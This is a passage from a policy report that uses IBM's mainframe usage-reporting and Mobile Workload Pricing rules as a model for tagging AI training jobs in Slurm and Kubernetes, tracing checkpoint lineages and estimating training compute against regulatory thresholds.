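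The percentage can also overstate how complete the records are, because the tool counts an hour as collected if at least one partition has both types of record for it. A machine could therefore score 100 per cent even if another partition's records were missing all month.

The tool therefore also lists each gap, with the partition and the time, and the customer must explain every one. IBM accepts the explanation that a partition ran only Linux, for example, but not that systems programmers were using it for experiments, because IBM charges for that work. The tool fills in an explanation for one-hour gaps itself, but the customer must still supply complete data.

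Customers can also ask the tool to ignore hours with complete records. If a company tests its disaster recovery plan in one partition from 7:30 one morning until 7:30 the next, IBM lets it exclude the partition until 11:00 on the second day, because the test still affects the four-hour average after it ends. IBM allows this only if the test systems did no useful work, such as production or software development.

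Other exclusions depend more on the customer's judgement. IBM does not publish a list of the unusual situations that qualify because, it says, nobody can predict them. It requires a written reason for each exclusion and "normally trusts" the customer's view. But it will contact a customer that repeatedly overrides the figures, such as at the end of every quarter.

The report lists each exclusion, so IBM can see what the customer asked the tool to ignore. If the customer instead deletes the SMF records or overwrites the tool's result, the report is invalid. A similar rule would suit training records. A developer might argue that a failed job should not count towards a compute threshold, but it would have to keep the job in the record and give its reason there.

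Some products, such as the COBOL compiler, do not produce type 89 records. The customer declares which partitions these products ran in, and the tool assumes that they ran whenever those partitions were online. IBM would question a declared product that the customer has no licence for, but it would find it harder to notice that a customer had left out one of the partitions where a licensed product ran.

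If a customer replaces a machine during the month, the tool produces two reports and cannot link them as records of the same work. The customer must add a comment naming the old and new machines to both reports. IBM then checks that the two collection percentages add up to at least 95 and bills each product at the higher of its two figures. A regulator would instead have to add the two figures for a training run that moved between clusters, because training compute accumulates.

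### Late reports and audits

If a report does not arrive by the ninth, IBM charges for a month at the machine's full capacity, and keeps doing so until it receives the next report. In Wesemael's example, the customer would pay for 2,000 MSUs instead of 1,500, a third more. This gives customers a strong reason to file on time, and IBM does not have to prove how much they used.

Under a compute threshold, by contrast, a developer that reports nothing has no duties unless someone shows that it crossed the threshold. A law could copy IBM's approach by presuming that a developer with a large cluster has exceeded the threshold until its records show otherwise. But IBM keeps an inventory of its customers' machines and licences, whereas a regulator may not know about every cluster a developer owns or rents.

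Customers must keep their type 70 and type 89 records for at least six months so that IBM can resolve questions. Six months would be too short for records of training compute, because a single training run can last longer and later fine-tuning may add to its total.

Each machine must also send IBM weekly system availability data that does not depend on the customer's SMF files. This function is usually set up at installation. IBM compares the data with the sub-capacity reports during audits and contacts the customer about large discrepancies. This check is important because the systems programmers who can suppress SMF records may also prepare the report, and deleting a record would not change the data the machine had already sent.

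IBM's contracts can provide for further checks. *Special Item 132-33* (2019) contains IBM's licence terms for US federal agencies, including clauses on compliance verification and on the circumvention of technological measures. It is hard to judge how well IBM's audits work, because there seem to be no public figures on how often they find a false report, and the zPrime lawsuit did not concern a false report.

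### A discount for requests from phones

Sub-capacity reports rely mainly on measurements, but in 2014 IBM introduced a discount, Mobile Workload Pricing, that also depended on how customers labelled their work. Banks were getting more requests from mobile apps, many from people repeatedly checking their balances. These requests could raise a bank's peak use, and so its software bill, without bringing in much revenue. Under the discount, IBM disregarded 60 per cent of the capacity used by transactions from phones and tablets. Requests from laptops and desktop computers did not qualify.

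A worked example comes from McCarthy (2014), in *Mobile workload pricing and z/OS connect*, a presentation for IBM Australia. In one hour, a partition uses 197 MSUs, of which mobile transactions account for 79:

adjusted use = total use − 0.6 × mobile use = 197 − 47 = 150 MSUs

The lower figure applies to all eligible software in the partition, including products the mobile transactions did not use. The tool repeats the calculation for every hour and then finds the new peak. In another of McCarthy's examples, the monthly peak falls from 1,404 to 1,231 MSUs.

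Only the peak affects the bill, so a customer that wanted to cheat would need to mislabel transactions only at busy times. Every hour counts equally toward a training total, so a false label would have the same effect whenever the job ran.

### Approving the method in advance

The mainframe could not determine by itself which transactions qualified. A balance request may run the same program and read the same data whether it comes from a phone or a laptop. Wesemael points out that the web server or application server handling the request usually dropped the device information before the request reached the mainframe. Customers had to find a way to pass it on.

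*Measuring CPU eligible for Mobile Workload Pricing* (Mitchell, 2014), an IBM guidance paper, explains that to count processor time as mobile, customers had to show that the requests came from a mobile device or application. They could not simply declare a share of their processor time to be mobile. The mobile requests had to be distinguished from others before they reached the mainframe.

Mitchell describes several ways to do this. A customer could send mobile requests to a separate network port, and CICS would record the port number with each transaction's processor time. In IMS, another of IBM's transaction-processing systems, the customer could give each mobile request a name beginning with "MOB". Both methods leave evidence for individual transactions, but the customer has to collect and process very detailed logs.

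A simpler method was to reserve one running copy of CICS for mobile work and count all its processor time as mobile. This required no transaction logs, but Mitchell acknowledges that it gave no direct evidence about any single transaction. If the network sent laptop requests to the reserved copy by mistake, the customer would claim the discount on them too.

Customers had to explain their chosen method to IBM in a supplement to the contract. According to IBM's *MWRT Version 3.1.0* (2014), they had to name the mobile application, the IBM programs it used and the source of the processor times. They also had to explain how they would tell mobile work from other work, and how they would capture and process the data. IBM had to approve the process, and it rejected any report that claimed the discount without a contract in place.

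Approval in advance means that the two sides settle the method before either knows which choice would give the lowest figure in a particular month. This could partly answer the objection to California's SB 27 that developers might choose the measurement method that makes their research share look smallest. A regulator could approve a developer's tagging method before training began and later check whether the developer had followed it. The approval would cover only the method's design, so an engineer could still enter the wrong model name while using an approved method.

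### The hourly file and its upper limit

Each month, the customer prepared a separate file for each family of products, such as CICS or DB2. Each file had one row per hour and one column per partition, listing the seconds of processor time that mobile transactions had used. The customer loaded these files and the SMF records into the Mobile Workload Reporting Tool, which replaced the ordinary reporting tool for customers that claimed the discount.

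The tool compared each hourly value in the file with the program's use in that partition, as shown in the type 89 records. If the declared mobile time exceeded the measured time in any hour, the tool displayed an error and would not create the report until the customer corrected the file.

This check caught impossible claims but not false ones within the limit. In another of Wesemael's illustrations, a partition uses 1,500 MSUs, of which CICS accounts for 400 and mobile transactions within CICS for 150. The correct discount is 90 MSUs, which leaves 1,410. If the customer labelled all its CICS work as mobile, the discount would be 240 MSUs and the adjusted figure 1,260. The tool would accept this because it rejects only mobile claims above the CICS total of 400.

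The limit would have been much weaker if the tool had compared the claim with the partition's total of 1,500 MSUs. A customer has less room to make a false claim when the measured total more closely matches the category the customer declares.

The check might also miss honest mistakes. Mitchell warns that the CICS record for a transaction already includes most of the processor time spent on its DB2 requests. A customer that also reported this time in its DB2 file would count it twice. Both files could still pass, because the tool compared each file with the usage of the program it covered.

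Suppose a developer had to report how it divided its cluster's 7.2 million accelerator-hours between training and serving customers. A limit of this kind would rule out a claim of eight million hours for serving customers, but not a claim that included the 480,000 hours of two mislabelled training jobs. A stricter test would compare the claim with the hours in which customer-serving software actually ran.

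IBM later added mobile pricing to the ordinary reporting tool, which still accepts the hourly files. Customers must keep the files and the processor times behind them for six months in case of an audit. They normally leave the hour-by-hour reductions out of the report, because IBM advises them to include that section only on request. An outside reviewer who saw only the report would therefore learn that the customer had claimed a discount, but would need more data to check it.

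### Moving the label into z/OS

Processing detailed transaction logs was expensive for customers, and IBM had to develop separate tools for each product. In December 2015 IBM completed an alternative, described in *OA47042*, which changed workload management, the part of z/OS that sorts incoming work into classes and sets its priority. Customers already wrote rules for this sorting, based on details such as the transaction's name. They could now add a reporting label to a rule, choosing "MOBILE" or one of two categories that IBM had reserved for future use. Work without a label counted as ordinary.

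z/OS then adds up the processor time of all the transactions that match a mobile rule and calculates their four-hour average. It puts the result in a field of the type 70 record, which customers already have to collect. The reporting tool takes the figure from there and subtracts 60 per cent of it, so the customer no longer has to prepare a file.

This removed several sources of error. Nobody has to copy or add up processor times by hand, and the mobile figure is part of the use that z/OS measures, so a typing mistake can't push it above the total. A classification rule also has to be in place when the transaction runs, whereas a customer preparing a file at the end of the month already knows which hours were busiest and could adjust the labels in those hours.

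The customer still writes the rules, though. Suppose a bank's rule labels everything that arrives at a certain port as mobile, and the bank later sends its laptop customers to the same port. z/OS would measure the laptop transactions correctly but label them as mobile. Since the type 70 field contains only a total, an auditor would also need to know which rules were active at the time and what was using the port.

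The new method may even leave an auditor with less evidence, because customers that use classification rules do not have to collect anything extra, while those that submit a file have to keep the data they compiled it from. A training cluster that attached tags automatically would need to keep the rules that assigned them and enough detail about each job to test whether the rules were right.

Automatic labels can also cause the opposite problem. The reporting tool applies the mobile reduction whenever it finds a figure above zero in the type 70 field, so a customer without the necessary contract must turn the reduction off. Systems that lack the 2015 update run the work normally but ignore the label, so the customer loses the discount on those systems.

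### Tailored Fit Pricing

IBM now also offers Tailored Fit Pricing, which can base the charge on total use over a period instead of the monthly peak. This method is closer to how a compute threshold works, because every hour of use adds to the total. IBM's listed offerings include one called DevTest and another for new applications, which suggests that the price can depend on the purpose of the work.

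Customers identify the work in each arrangement, which IBM calls a solution, with a 64-character code. They can assign a solution a whole partition or only a group of work within one. The reporting tool then adds up the usage of all work with the same code. In one of IBM's sample reports, a solution consists of five groups in two partitions plus all of a third partition, and the total is 184,311 MSUs. This is much like adding up the compute used by all training jobs with the same model name.

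The tool also removes this work from the figures for ordinary sub-capacity pricing. In another sample report, the machine's busiest hour comes to 293 MSUs, of which 156 belong to Tailored Fit solutions and 137 remain under ordinary pricing. Work that a customer takes out of a solution therefore appears in the ordinary figures. A regulator could ask developers to account for all their accelerator-hours in the same way. A developer could still assign hours to the wrong model, but it would have to report them somewhere.

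Because a gap at any time can now lower the bill, the tool measures missing data in minutes. In IBM's example, a solution could have been active for 3,600 minutes on one system and 1,440 on another, and the records are missing 60 of those minutes. The customer must explain missing time if it exceeds a limit that IBM sets.

The rules for unusual events are also stricter. If a program gets stuck in a loop, IBM normally requires the customer to estimate how much extra processor time the fault caused and exclude only that, rather than all of the partition's use. This keeps hours of legitimate work in the report, but it replaces a measured figure with an estimate by the customer, who benefits from the exclusion.

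The federal licence terms of 2019 describe a similar contract based on total use. The agency pays a fixed monthly charge that covers an agreed number of MSUs for the year, and pays extra for anything above that. If it uses 10,900 MSUs out of 11,000, it can carry the remaining 100 over to the next year. An agency that underreported its use by 100 MSUs would therefore save at most the price of those 100. With a compute threshold, a developer can gain far more from a small false reduction, because moving its reported total from just above the threshold to just below it avoids all the duties.

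## How tags could be attached to training jobs and joined into one run

AI clusters already keep job accounts, much as z/OS does. Many schedule jobs with Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, or Kubernetes, which comes from running web services. Both can label a job and reject one that lacks a label, so a training tag would need little new software. It is harder to join the jobs of one training run, which can number more than a hundred, and to link that run to the earlier ones it builds on.

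### Labels that schedulers already record

Slurm charges each job to a single account, usually a department or a research grant. It can also record a workload characterization key, a second label that cuts across accounts. *Workload Characterization Key (WCKey) Management*, from Slurm's maintainer, SchedMD, gives the example of a climate project with members in the physics and computer science departments. A site can total usage by account to see what each department used, or by key to see what the project used. An AI model is like the climate project in that the teams training it at different stages may charge different accounts.

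Enforcement is off by default, according to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*. A site can choose to require an association, which is a registered combination of cluster, account and user, sometimes with a partition (a group of machines). It can also enforce keys, so that Slurm rejects a job that names a key the administrators have not given to that user.

Without enforcement, a misspelt key silently becomes a new one. If one engineer types "heron2" and another "heron-2", Slurm reports two projects, each with part of the hours.

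Slurm handles defaults better than the mainframe products described earlier. When a user names no key, it records the user's default with an asterisk in front, so a reviewer can see how many hours were labeled by default. But a search for the plain key misses the starred entries, so a total based on it would be too low. Enforcing keys doesn't remove this problem, because Slurm still accepts a job without a key if the user has a default.

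| Label | Attached to | Can a site make it compulsory? | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm account | Job | Yes, with a setting | A list for each user |
| Slurm key | Job | Yes, with a setting | A list for each user, or free text if not enforced |
| Slurm job name or comment | Job | Only with the site's own code | Free text |
| Kubernetes label | Job or other object | Yes, with an admission rule | Short free text, unless the rule restricts it |
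| Cloud cost tag | Rented machine or storage | Yes, with a policy | Free text, unless the policy restricts it |

A site can add its own code to Slurm through a job-submit plugin, the counterpart of a mainframe validation exit. In the support request *Job categories for reporting* (Davis, 2018), an administrator considered using such a plugin to make users state a category, such as machine learning or computational chemistry. Slurm's support staff suggested a key instead. In another request, *Charge back for specific users* (SchedMD), they recommended a filter that adds the right key based on the job's partition, as better than relying on users. This works if each partition serves one project, but on a training cluster several models may share a partition.

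Slurm administrators can also change a label after the job has ended. A manual page hosted by RPTU, a German university, lists the comment, the key and the trackable resources (quantities such as the number of GPUs) among the job fields that an accounting command can modify. Slurm's database alone would therefore be weak evidence against a developer that administers it.

Kubernetes labels are pairs such as "model: heron-2". An admission rule, which runs when someone asks the cluster to create or change an object, can reject a job without a label, check the label's value against a list, or fill in the value. If the rule depends on an outside service that fails to respond, a setting determines whether the cluster rejects the job or lets it through. For a legal tag, the cluster would have to reject the job. Kubernetes has no built-in long-term accounting database, so the site has to copy the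 labels and usage data elsewhere before they disappear.

Cloud cost tags are less suitable because they are attached to the rented machine, not the job. A developer that rents a thousand machines for a year may train several models on them under one tag.

### A minimal tag

IBM's sample JOB statement from earlier shows how much a training tag would have to add:

`//JOB45  JOB  (CFH1,2G14,15,,,,2)`

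The table compares it with a tag for the example run of thirty one-day jobs, using an imaginary developer and model:

| Field | JOB statement | Training tag |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | CFH1, the accounting number | Example Lab |
| Model lineage | none | Heron 2 |
| Run | none (JOB45 names a single job) | heron2-pretrain-01 |
| Parent checkpoint | none | 7c1e90b4 |
| Training stage | none | Pre-training |
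| Purpose | none | Intended for release |
| Expected compute | 15, the estimated minutes | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP for the run |

The developer field names the organisation legally responsible for the model. The scheduler could fill it in from the user's login, but the login may identify only one partner in a joint project.

The lineage is the chain of earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and training stages from which a model descends. For example, the largest model in the first version of Apertus, a family of open Swiss language models, has 70 billion weights. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) puts its main training at over 6 million GPU-hours. Its successor started from those weights, and the training logs published in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) imply about 1.8 million further GPU-hours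 before fine-tuning. A record that began with the successor would leave out more than three quarters of the combined hours.

The run field gives all the jobs in a run a common name. The parent checkpoint field identifies the weights a job starts from. Its value is "none" for the first job of a model trained from scratch, and the checkpoint saved by the previous job for each later one. The sample value is a shortened hash, which software can compute, so no one has to type it.

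The hash should cover only the weights, not the whole checkpoint file. The file also holds the optimizer state, the working data that the software needs to continue training. Xu and colleagues report that removing this data shrinks a checkpoint of their largest model from about 1.2 terabytes to 132 gigabytes. They removed it from intermediate checkpoints to save space, and rearranged it when the run moved to more machines. Either change would alter a hash of the whole file, even though the weights stayed the same.

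The stage could come from a fixed list, such as pre-training, continued pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with room for new methods. The purpose is harder to standardise because it can change during training.

The expected compute in a tag should refer to the whole run, since a one-day job is a poor guide to the total. The estimate will sometimes be wrong for reasons nobody could predict. For example, training of the larger Apertus 1.5 model stopped before it had used all the planned data because the project needed the machines for its next model. The tag should therefore keep the first estimate and the date of every revision.

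People would have to choose the lineage, stage, purpose and expected compute. Software could supply the other three fields for most jobs, as long as each restart inherits the run name.

### Why a run is not a job

Restarts alone can split a run into hundreds of jobs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. Depending on the software, the scheduler might record each restart as a new job or as another attempt at the same one.

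The Apertus 1.5 logs give a more recent count from a public supercomputer, Alps in Switzerland. Every Slurm job opened a new segment in the log:

| Training on Apertus 1.5 | Largest model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used | 512 | 256 |
| Segments in the three main stages | 101 | 35 |
| Segments while extending the context window | 29 | 6 |
| Total segments | 130 | 41 |
| Total hours | 867 | 265 |

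The average segment for the largest model lasted less than seven hours, partly because of failures but also because Alps serves many scientific projects. For about two weeks another project needed the entire machine, so the Apertus team trained at night and at weekends.

Queue rules can also split a run into several jobs. According to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, the supercomputing centre raised its time limit to 48 hours per job. A three-month run would still need at least 45 jobs, even without failures.

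Coles and colleagues describe how they chained such jobs. Slurm warned each job shortly before its time ran out, and the job saved a final checkpoint and stopped. Slurm's "singleton" option prevented two copies of the same training job from running at once. The option applies to jobs with the same name and user, so the job name served as an informal run name. If a colleague restarted the training under another login, the new job would not be linked to the earlier ones.

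People are most likely to introduce errors in tags when they restart jobs by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on another family of open language models, says that someone had to submit a new job after every interruption caused by an error. Automatic restarts can copy the tag. Lablup, a Korean infrastructure company, studied 12 chains of automatic retries on a cluster of 504 GPUs, with 73 attempts in total, typically 11 minutes apart. Copying the tag from the first attempt in each chain would have labelled all the later ones, but it would also have repeated any mistake in that tag.

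Lablup's software already has a unit larger than a process, called a session. When a machine fails, the process ends but the session keeps its progress up to the last checkpoint. A session is closer to a training run, but not the same, since the company recorded 224 multi-machine training sessions over 73 days.

### Following the checkpoints

A run name makes it easy to add up the jobs in a run, and the parent checkpoints show whether any are missing.

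Suppose the developer in the example run again puts another model's name on two jobs, 11 and 12. Job 13 carries the right name, but its parent is the checkpoint that job 12 saved. Anyone who follows the chain back from job 13 will find the two jobs booked to the other model, which reconciliation would miss, and can add them to the total.

To hide the two jobs, the developer would also have to falsify job 13's parent, for example by naming the checkpoint from job 10. This is easy if an engineer types in the value and harder if the training software computes the hash whenever it loads or saves weights, though a developer could alter that software too. The false chain would still contain an unexplained two-day gap, but the gap could have an innocent cause.

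The chain also separates abandoned work from work that led to the finished model. The Apertus team discarded its first attempt at the opening stage for the smaller model. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each step changes the weights, was too high, and the launch scripts had missed part of the training text because the files were scattered across personal directories. Both attempts belonged to the same project and could easily have had the same job name, but only the second led to the released weights.

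*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours by stage for its released lineage, about 53,000 in total. The total leaves out discarded runs, retries, tests and experimental branches. Even this careful list mixes two measures. One stage counts all the time the cluster was allocated, including startup and recovery, while the reinforcement learning entry counts only the released run. A developer can make such choices in good faith, but a regulator can't judge the choices unless the record includes the excluded jobs.

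The excluded part may be large. Xu and colleagues logged roughly 2 million of the project's 9 million allocated GPU-hours as production training for both models. The other 7 million covered work such as fine-tuning, evaluation and small experiments, as well as training phases missing from the logs. Without tags, these hours are difficult to divide afterwards. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a biology benchmark, omits some work from its compute audit because the job names did not identify it reliably.

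### How many jobs would need a tag

A tagging rule could cover most training compute without affecting most jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of records from 2023 for Seren and Kalos, two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, studied an 800-GPU cluster in Japan that a single medical AI project used:

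| Cluster | Type of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seren | Pre-training | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Kalos | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| SAKURAONE | 17 or more machines | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in the period, of which roughly 640, or about a hundred a month, were for pre-training. Nearly 93 per cent of all the jobs were evaluations, which together used less than 1 per cent of the GPU time. The Shanghai researchers had to infer each job's type from its name and the division that ran it, so these shares are partly based on declarations.

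Requiring tags only above a minimum job size would spare most users the extra work, but on SAKURAONE a minimum of 17 machines would have left more than a quarter of the GPU time untagged. It would also give developers a reason to split their work into smaller jobs. Splitting is difficult in pre-training, where the accelerators constantly exchange results, but much easier for work such as generating training data, which many small jobs can do independently. A safer rule would require a tag on any job, whatever its size, that changes the weights of a registered model or produces data for it.

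The rule also has to include jobs that did not finish normally. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5 per cent of GPU time, so counting only jobs marked "completed" would have missed most of the compute. Konishi and colleagues explain that teams often set a high maximum number of training steps, watch the results and stop when further training no longer helps, so a cancelled job can produce the final model.

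### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. On large clusters, these steps often run at the same time on separate GPUs. The trainer repeatedly sends new weights to the GPUs that generate the attempts.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run of this kind on about 10,500 GPUs. For every GPU that trained the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others generated attempts. If only the trainer's jobs carried the tag, the record would cover between 16 and 20 per cent of the GPUs. If all the GPUs worked throughout the four weeks, the record would include 1.1 to 1.4 million of about 7.1 million GPU-hours.

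The training job and the jobs that generate attempts should share a run name, and each job's tag should also record its role. Whether generation counts towards a threshold is a legal question, and separate totals for each role would let a regulator apply either answer. Developers would still declare the roles themselves, and these would be hard to check from the hardware. Generating attempts uses much the same software as answering customers, so a developer could record some of it as customer service.

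Some supporting work may run under a different scheduler. For Apertus 1.5, the GPU jobs ran under Slurm, while the programs that scored the attempts ran on CPUs in a separate Kubernetes cluster. Leaving out the scoring would not change the GPU-hour total here, but it would if another large model did the scoring.

### Several models, parents or sites

Some jobs serve more than one model. The Apertus team trained a temporary version of the smaller model to find out which questions it could answer unaided. The team used the results to choose training data for both released models, but neither inherited the temporary model's weights. A chain of parent checkpoints would not record this job, so the tag needs a second kind of link for models that supplied data but not weights.

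Shared work also creates a risk of double counting. If two models descend from the same pre-training run, its compute counts toward the lineage of each, so the totals for all models can add up to more than the cluster supplied. A regulator should reconcile the jobs with the cluster's total and calculate the lineages separately. Mainframe billing software can double count in a similar way if it adds together SMF's interval, step and job records.

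A model can also have several parents, so the parent field has to accept a list. Reflection AI, for example, trained separate expert versions of Beam and merged them through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. A parent may also belong to a different company. The SAKURAONE project continued training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, but had no job records for their earlier training. Its tag could identify the published weights, but the figure for earlier compute would have to come from Meta or Alibaba, or from an estimate.

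Continuous training has no clear last job, because a developer might update a model every night and release a new version whenever the results are good enough. Each saved checkpoint could record the total compute used to produce it, including the compute used for the checkpoints it was built from, so that every release has a total as of its date. If the hashes were genuine, a developer could not then reset the count by giving the same weights a new name.

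A run that uses several sites needs a name that no single scheduler assigns. Slurm keeps its keys separately for each cluster, so an administrator would have to register the same key at every site. Two clusters may also give unrelated jobs the same number, so each job's record should combine the site, the job number and the shared run name. Each site would report only its own accelerators, because if a coordinating site reported the whole run, the other sites' hours would be counted twice.

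### Where to enforce the tag

The tag could be a condition for starting a job at three places:

| Place | Who declares | Who keeps the record | What the record-keeper can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's scheduler | Its engineers | Developer | Accelerators, hours and outcome of each job |
| Cloud provider | Developer, as a customer | Provider | Each job if the provider runs the scheduler, otherwise the machines rented |
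| Hardware owner | Developer, through any provider in between | Owner | Which machines a tenant had, and when |

Enforcing tags in the developer's own scheduler would be cheapest and would produce the most detailed records. Slurm and Kubernetes already provide the necessary checks, and the engineers know which model they are training. The main practical drawback would be delay. A faulty check that blocked a restart of the example run for an hour would leave 10,000 accelerators idle. A restart should therefore inherit the run's approved tag automatically, and only a new run or a changed purpose should need a new declaration. The obvious weakness is that the developer would write the rules, administer the database and benefit from a low total.

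A cloud provider has less reason to falsify the record, but what it can see depends on the service. SAKURAONE's provider ran the scheduler and could measure the size, duration, outcome and GPU use of every job. Konishi and colleagues, who work for the provider, inferred from the daily number of jobs of each size that the project was probably moving from continued pre-training to fine-tuning in mid-February 2025. A provider that rents out bare machines, where customers install their own schedulers, would see only that the machines were in use. It could require customers to declare a developer before renting the machines, but it could not check each job for a tag.

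Developers have a reasonable objection to giving a cloud provider the full tag. The model's name, purpose and expected compute could reveal an unreleased product and its scale, and some providers develop competing models. The objection is weaker for job sizes and hours, because a provider that runs the scheduler already has them.

Sharing operational records can also help a developer. The cluster in Lablup's study involved five companies, including SK Telecom, which ran the cloud service, and Upstage, which developed the model. Training took more than eight hours to start until the companies compared measurements from the model software, scheduler, network and storage. They found the cause and cut the time to less than eight minutes. But these companies had chosen to work together, so the case gives little reason to expect rivals to be as open.

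The hardware owner would be best placed to notice machines missing from everyone else's records, but it would know the least about what they were doing. For example, it may lease a whole building to a cloud company that divides the machines among customers. Even an owner that also operates the system needs a dated record of how it assigns machines. At Alps, staff can move machines from one platform to another by relabeling and reconfiguring them, and they did this to speed up the Apertus training. Requiring the owner to inspect every job would be the most intrusive option, because the owner would need access to software that tenants normally control.

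A combination would probably work best for rented clusters. The developer's scheduler would check the full tag and send the provider only a random run number at the start of each job. The provider would store that number with the machines and hours, while the developer would keep the list that links it to a model. A regulator could ask both for their records and join them. The provider would not learn the model's name or purpose. The developer could not move old hours to another run without contradicting the provider's copy, although it could still give the wrong run number at the start.

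Developers that own their clusters have no provider to hold the second copy. The same company would declare the tag, run the scheduler and control the hardware. To create an independent record, a law would have to require the developer to send the job entries to someone else as they are made.

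## From tagged jobs to a declared total of training compute

Job records list accelerators and hours, but compute thresholds are set in floating-point operations. To declare a total in those units, a developer has to estimate how fast the accelerators worked, add the compute of earlier stages and decide which jobs count as training. Any of these steps can change the total more than a few wrong tags would.

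### Two estimates for one model

The hardware-based estimate starts from the job records:

FLOP = accelerators × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

The parameter-based estimate ignores the machines and starts from the model:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Erben and colleagues explain that the factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token needs a twentieth of the arithmetic of one that uses them all.

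The largest model in the first version of Apertus, the Swiss family described earlier, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's own figure in *Apertus* is 6.74 × 10^24, 7 per cent more than the short formula gives. The formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in a text, which probably explains most of the gap. Erben and colleagues find a similar difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

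For the hardware-based estimate, the team reports about 6 million GPU-hours. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for this generation of Nvidia chip. At full speed, the GPUs would have performed 2.14 × 10^25 operations, so the estimate depends on the utilisation:

| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Estimate (FLOP) |
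|---|---|---|
| 50% | Assumed in the Commission's worked examples | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| 43% | Upper figure reported for Llama 3.1 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 38% | Lower figure reported for Llama 3.1 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 32% | Value that reproduces the Apertus team's total | 6.8 × 10^24 |

The Llama figures appear in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Apertus would exceed the European threshold for systemic risk at 50 per cent, but not at the other three values. The Commission chose 50 per cent only to illustrate the formula, but a regulator that used it as a default would have misclassified Apertus.

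The hours are uncertain too. The Apertus team considers 6 million GPU-hours an underestimate and also gives a figure that includes overheads. That figure is 4,096 GPUs for about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would put utilisation at only 21 per cent. A utilisation figure is therefore valid only for the hours over which it was measured. If a developer measures speed while training runs smoothly and multiplies it by hours that include restarts, the compute total will be too high.

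Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token and dividing by the peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware formula gives back the parameter-based estimate. The two estimates are independent only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as counters on the chips.

Counters on the chips would also include recomputation. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and calculates them again later. If it recalculates all of them, it performs eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, a third more. The Commission leaves recomputation out of the total, as does the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

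The record must also include the number format. A chip can typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so using the peak speed for the wrong format would double or halve the total. The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues all count an operation the same way whatever its precision.

### How far apart the estimates are

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4 (standard deviation 0.68). They were strongly correlated across the group (R² = 0.897), but this is little help near a threshold, where a factor of 1.4 can decide whether the law applies.

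Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is √1.4, or 1.18, times the lower one. But the study's annex recommends the harmonic mean, which can fall on the other side of the threshold. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, just below it.

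Averaging limits the effect of a false figure. A developer that halved one estimate would lower the geometric mean of the two by only 29 per cent. But averaging can also make a good estimate worse. A developer normally knows its model's size and the number of training tokens, so its parameter-based figure may be accurate to within a few per cent, and averaging it with a figure based on a rough guess at utilisation would add error. The legal total should probably use the more reliable estimate, with the other kept as a check.

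### Adding up a lineage

The total for a model includes the compute of the model it started from:

model's total = parent's total + sum of (accelerators × seconds × peak speed × utilisation) over the run's tagged jobs

Xu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 on about 2 trillion more tokens, starting from the earlier weights. The parameter formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for this stage and 7.1 × 10^24 for the lineage, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

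The new stage accounts for 12 per cent of those operations but about 23 per cent of the GPU-hours. It took more than twice as many GPU-hours per token as the original training, perhaps partly because some of the texts were much longer. Applying the original run's utilisation to the later jobs would therefore overstate their compute, so each stage needs its own utilisation figure.

The sum matters most when a run consists of many small jobs. The table shows how many jobs of each size it takes to pass the thresholds, using the earlier example's accelerators at 40 per cent utilisation:

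| Size of each job | FLOP per job | Jobs to pass 10^25 | Jobs to pass 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 accelerators for a day | 3.5 × 10^23 | 29 | 290 |
| 1,000 accelerators for a day | 3.5 × 10^22 | 290 | 2,894 |
| 1,000 accelerators for six hours | 8.6 × 10^21 | 1,158 | 11,575 |
| 64 accelerators for six hours | 5.5 × 10^20 | 18,085 | 180,845 |

Even the largest of these jobs uses less than a twenty-eighth of the European threshold. A rule that applied the threshold to each job separately would cover none of them, and the smallest jobs look like ordinary research.

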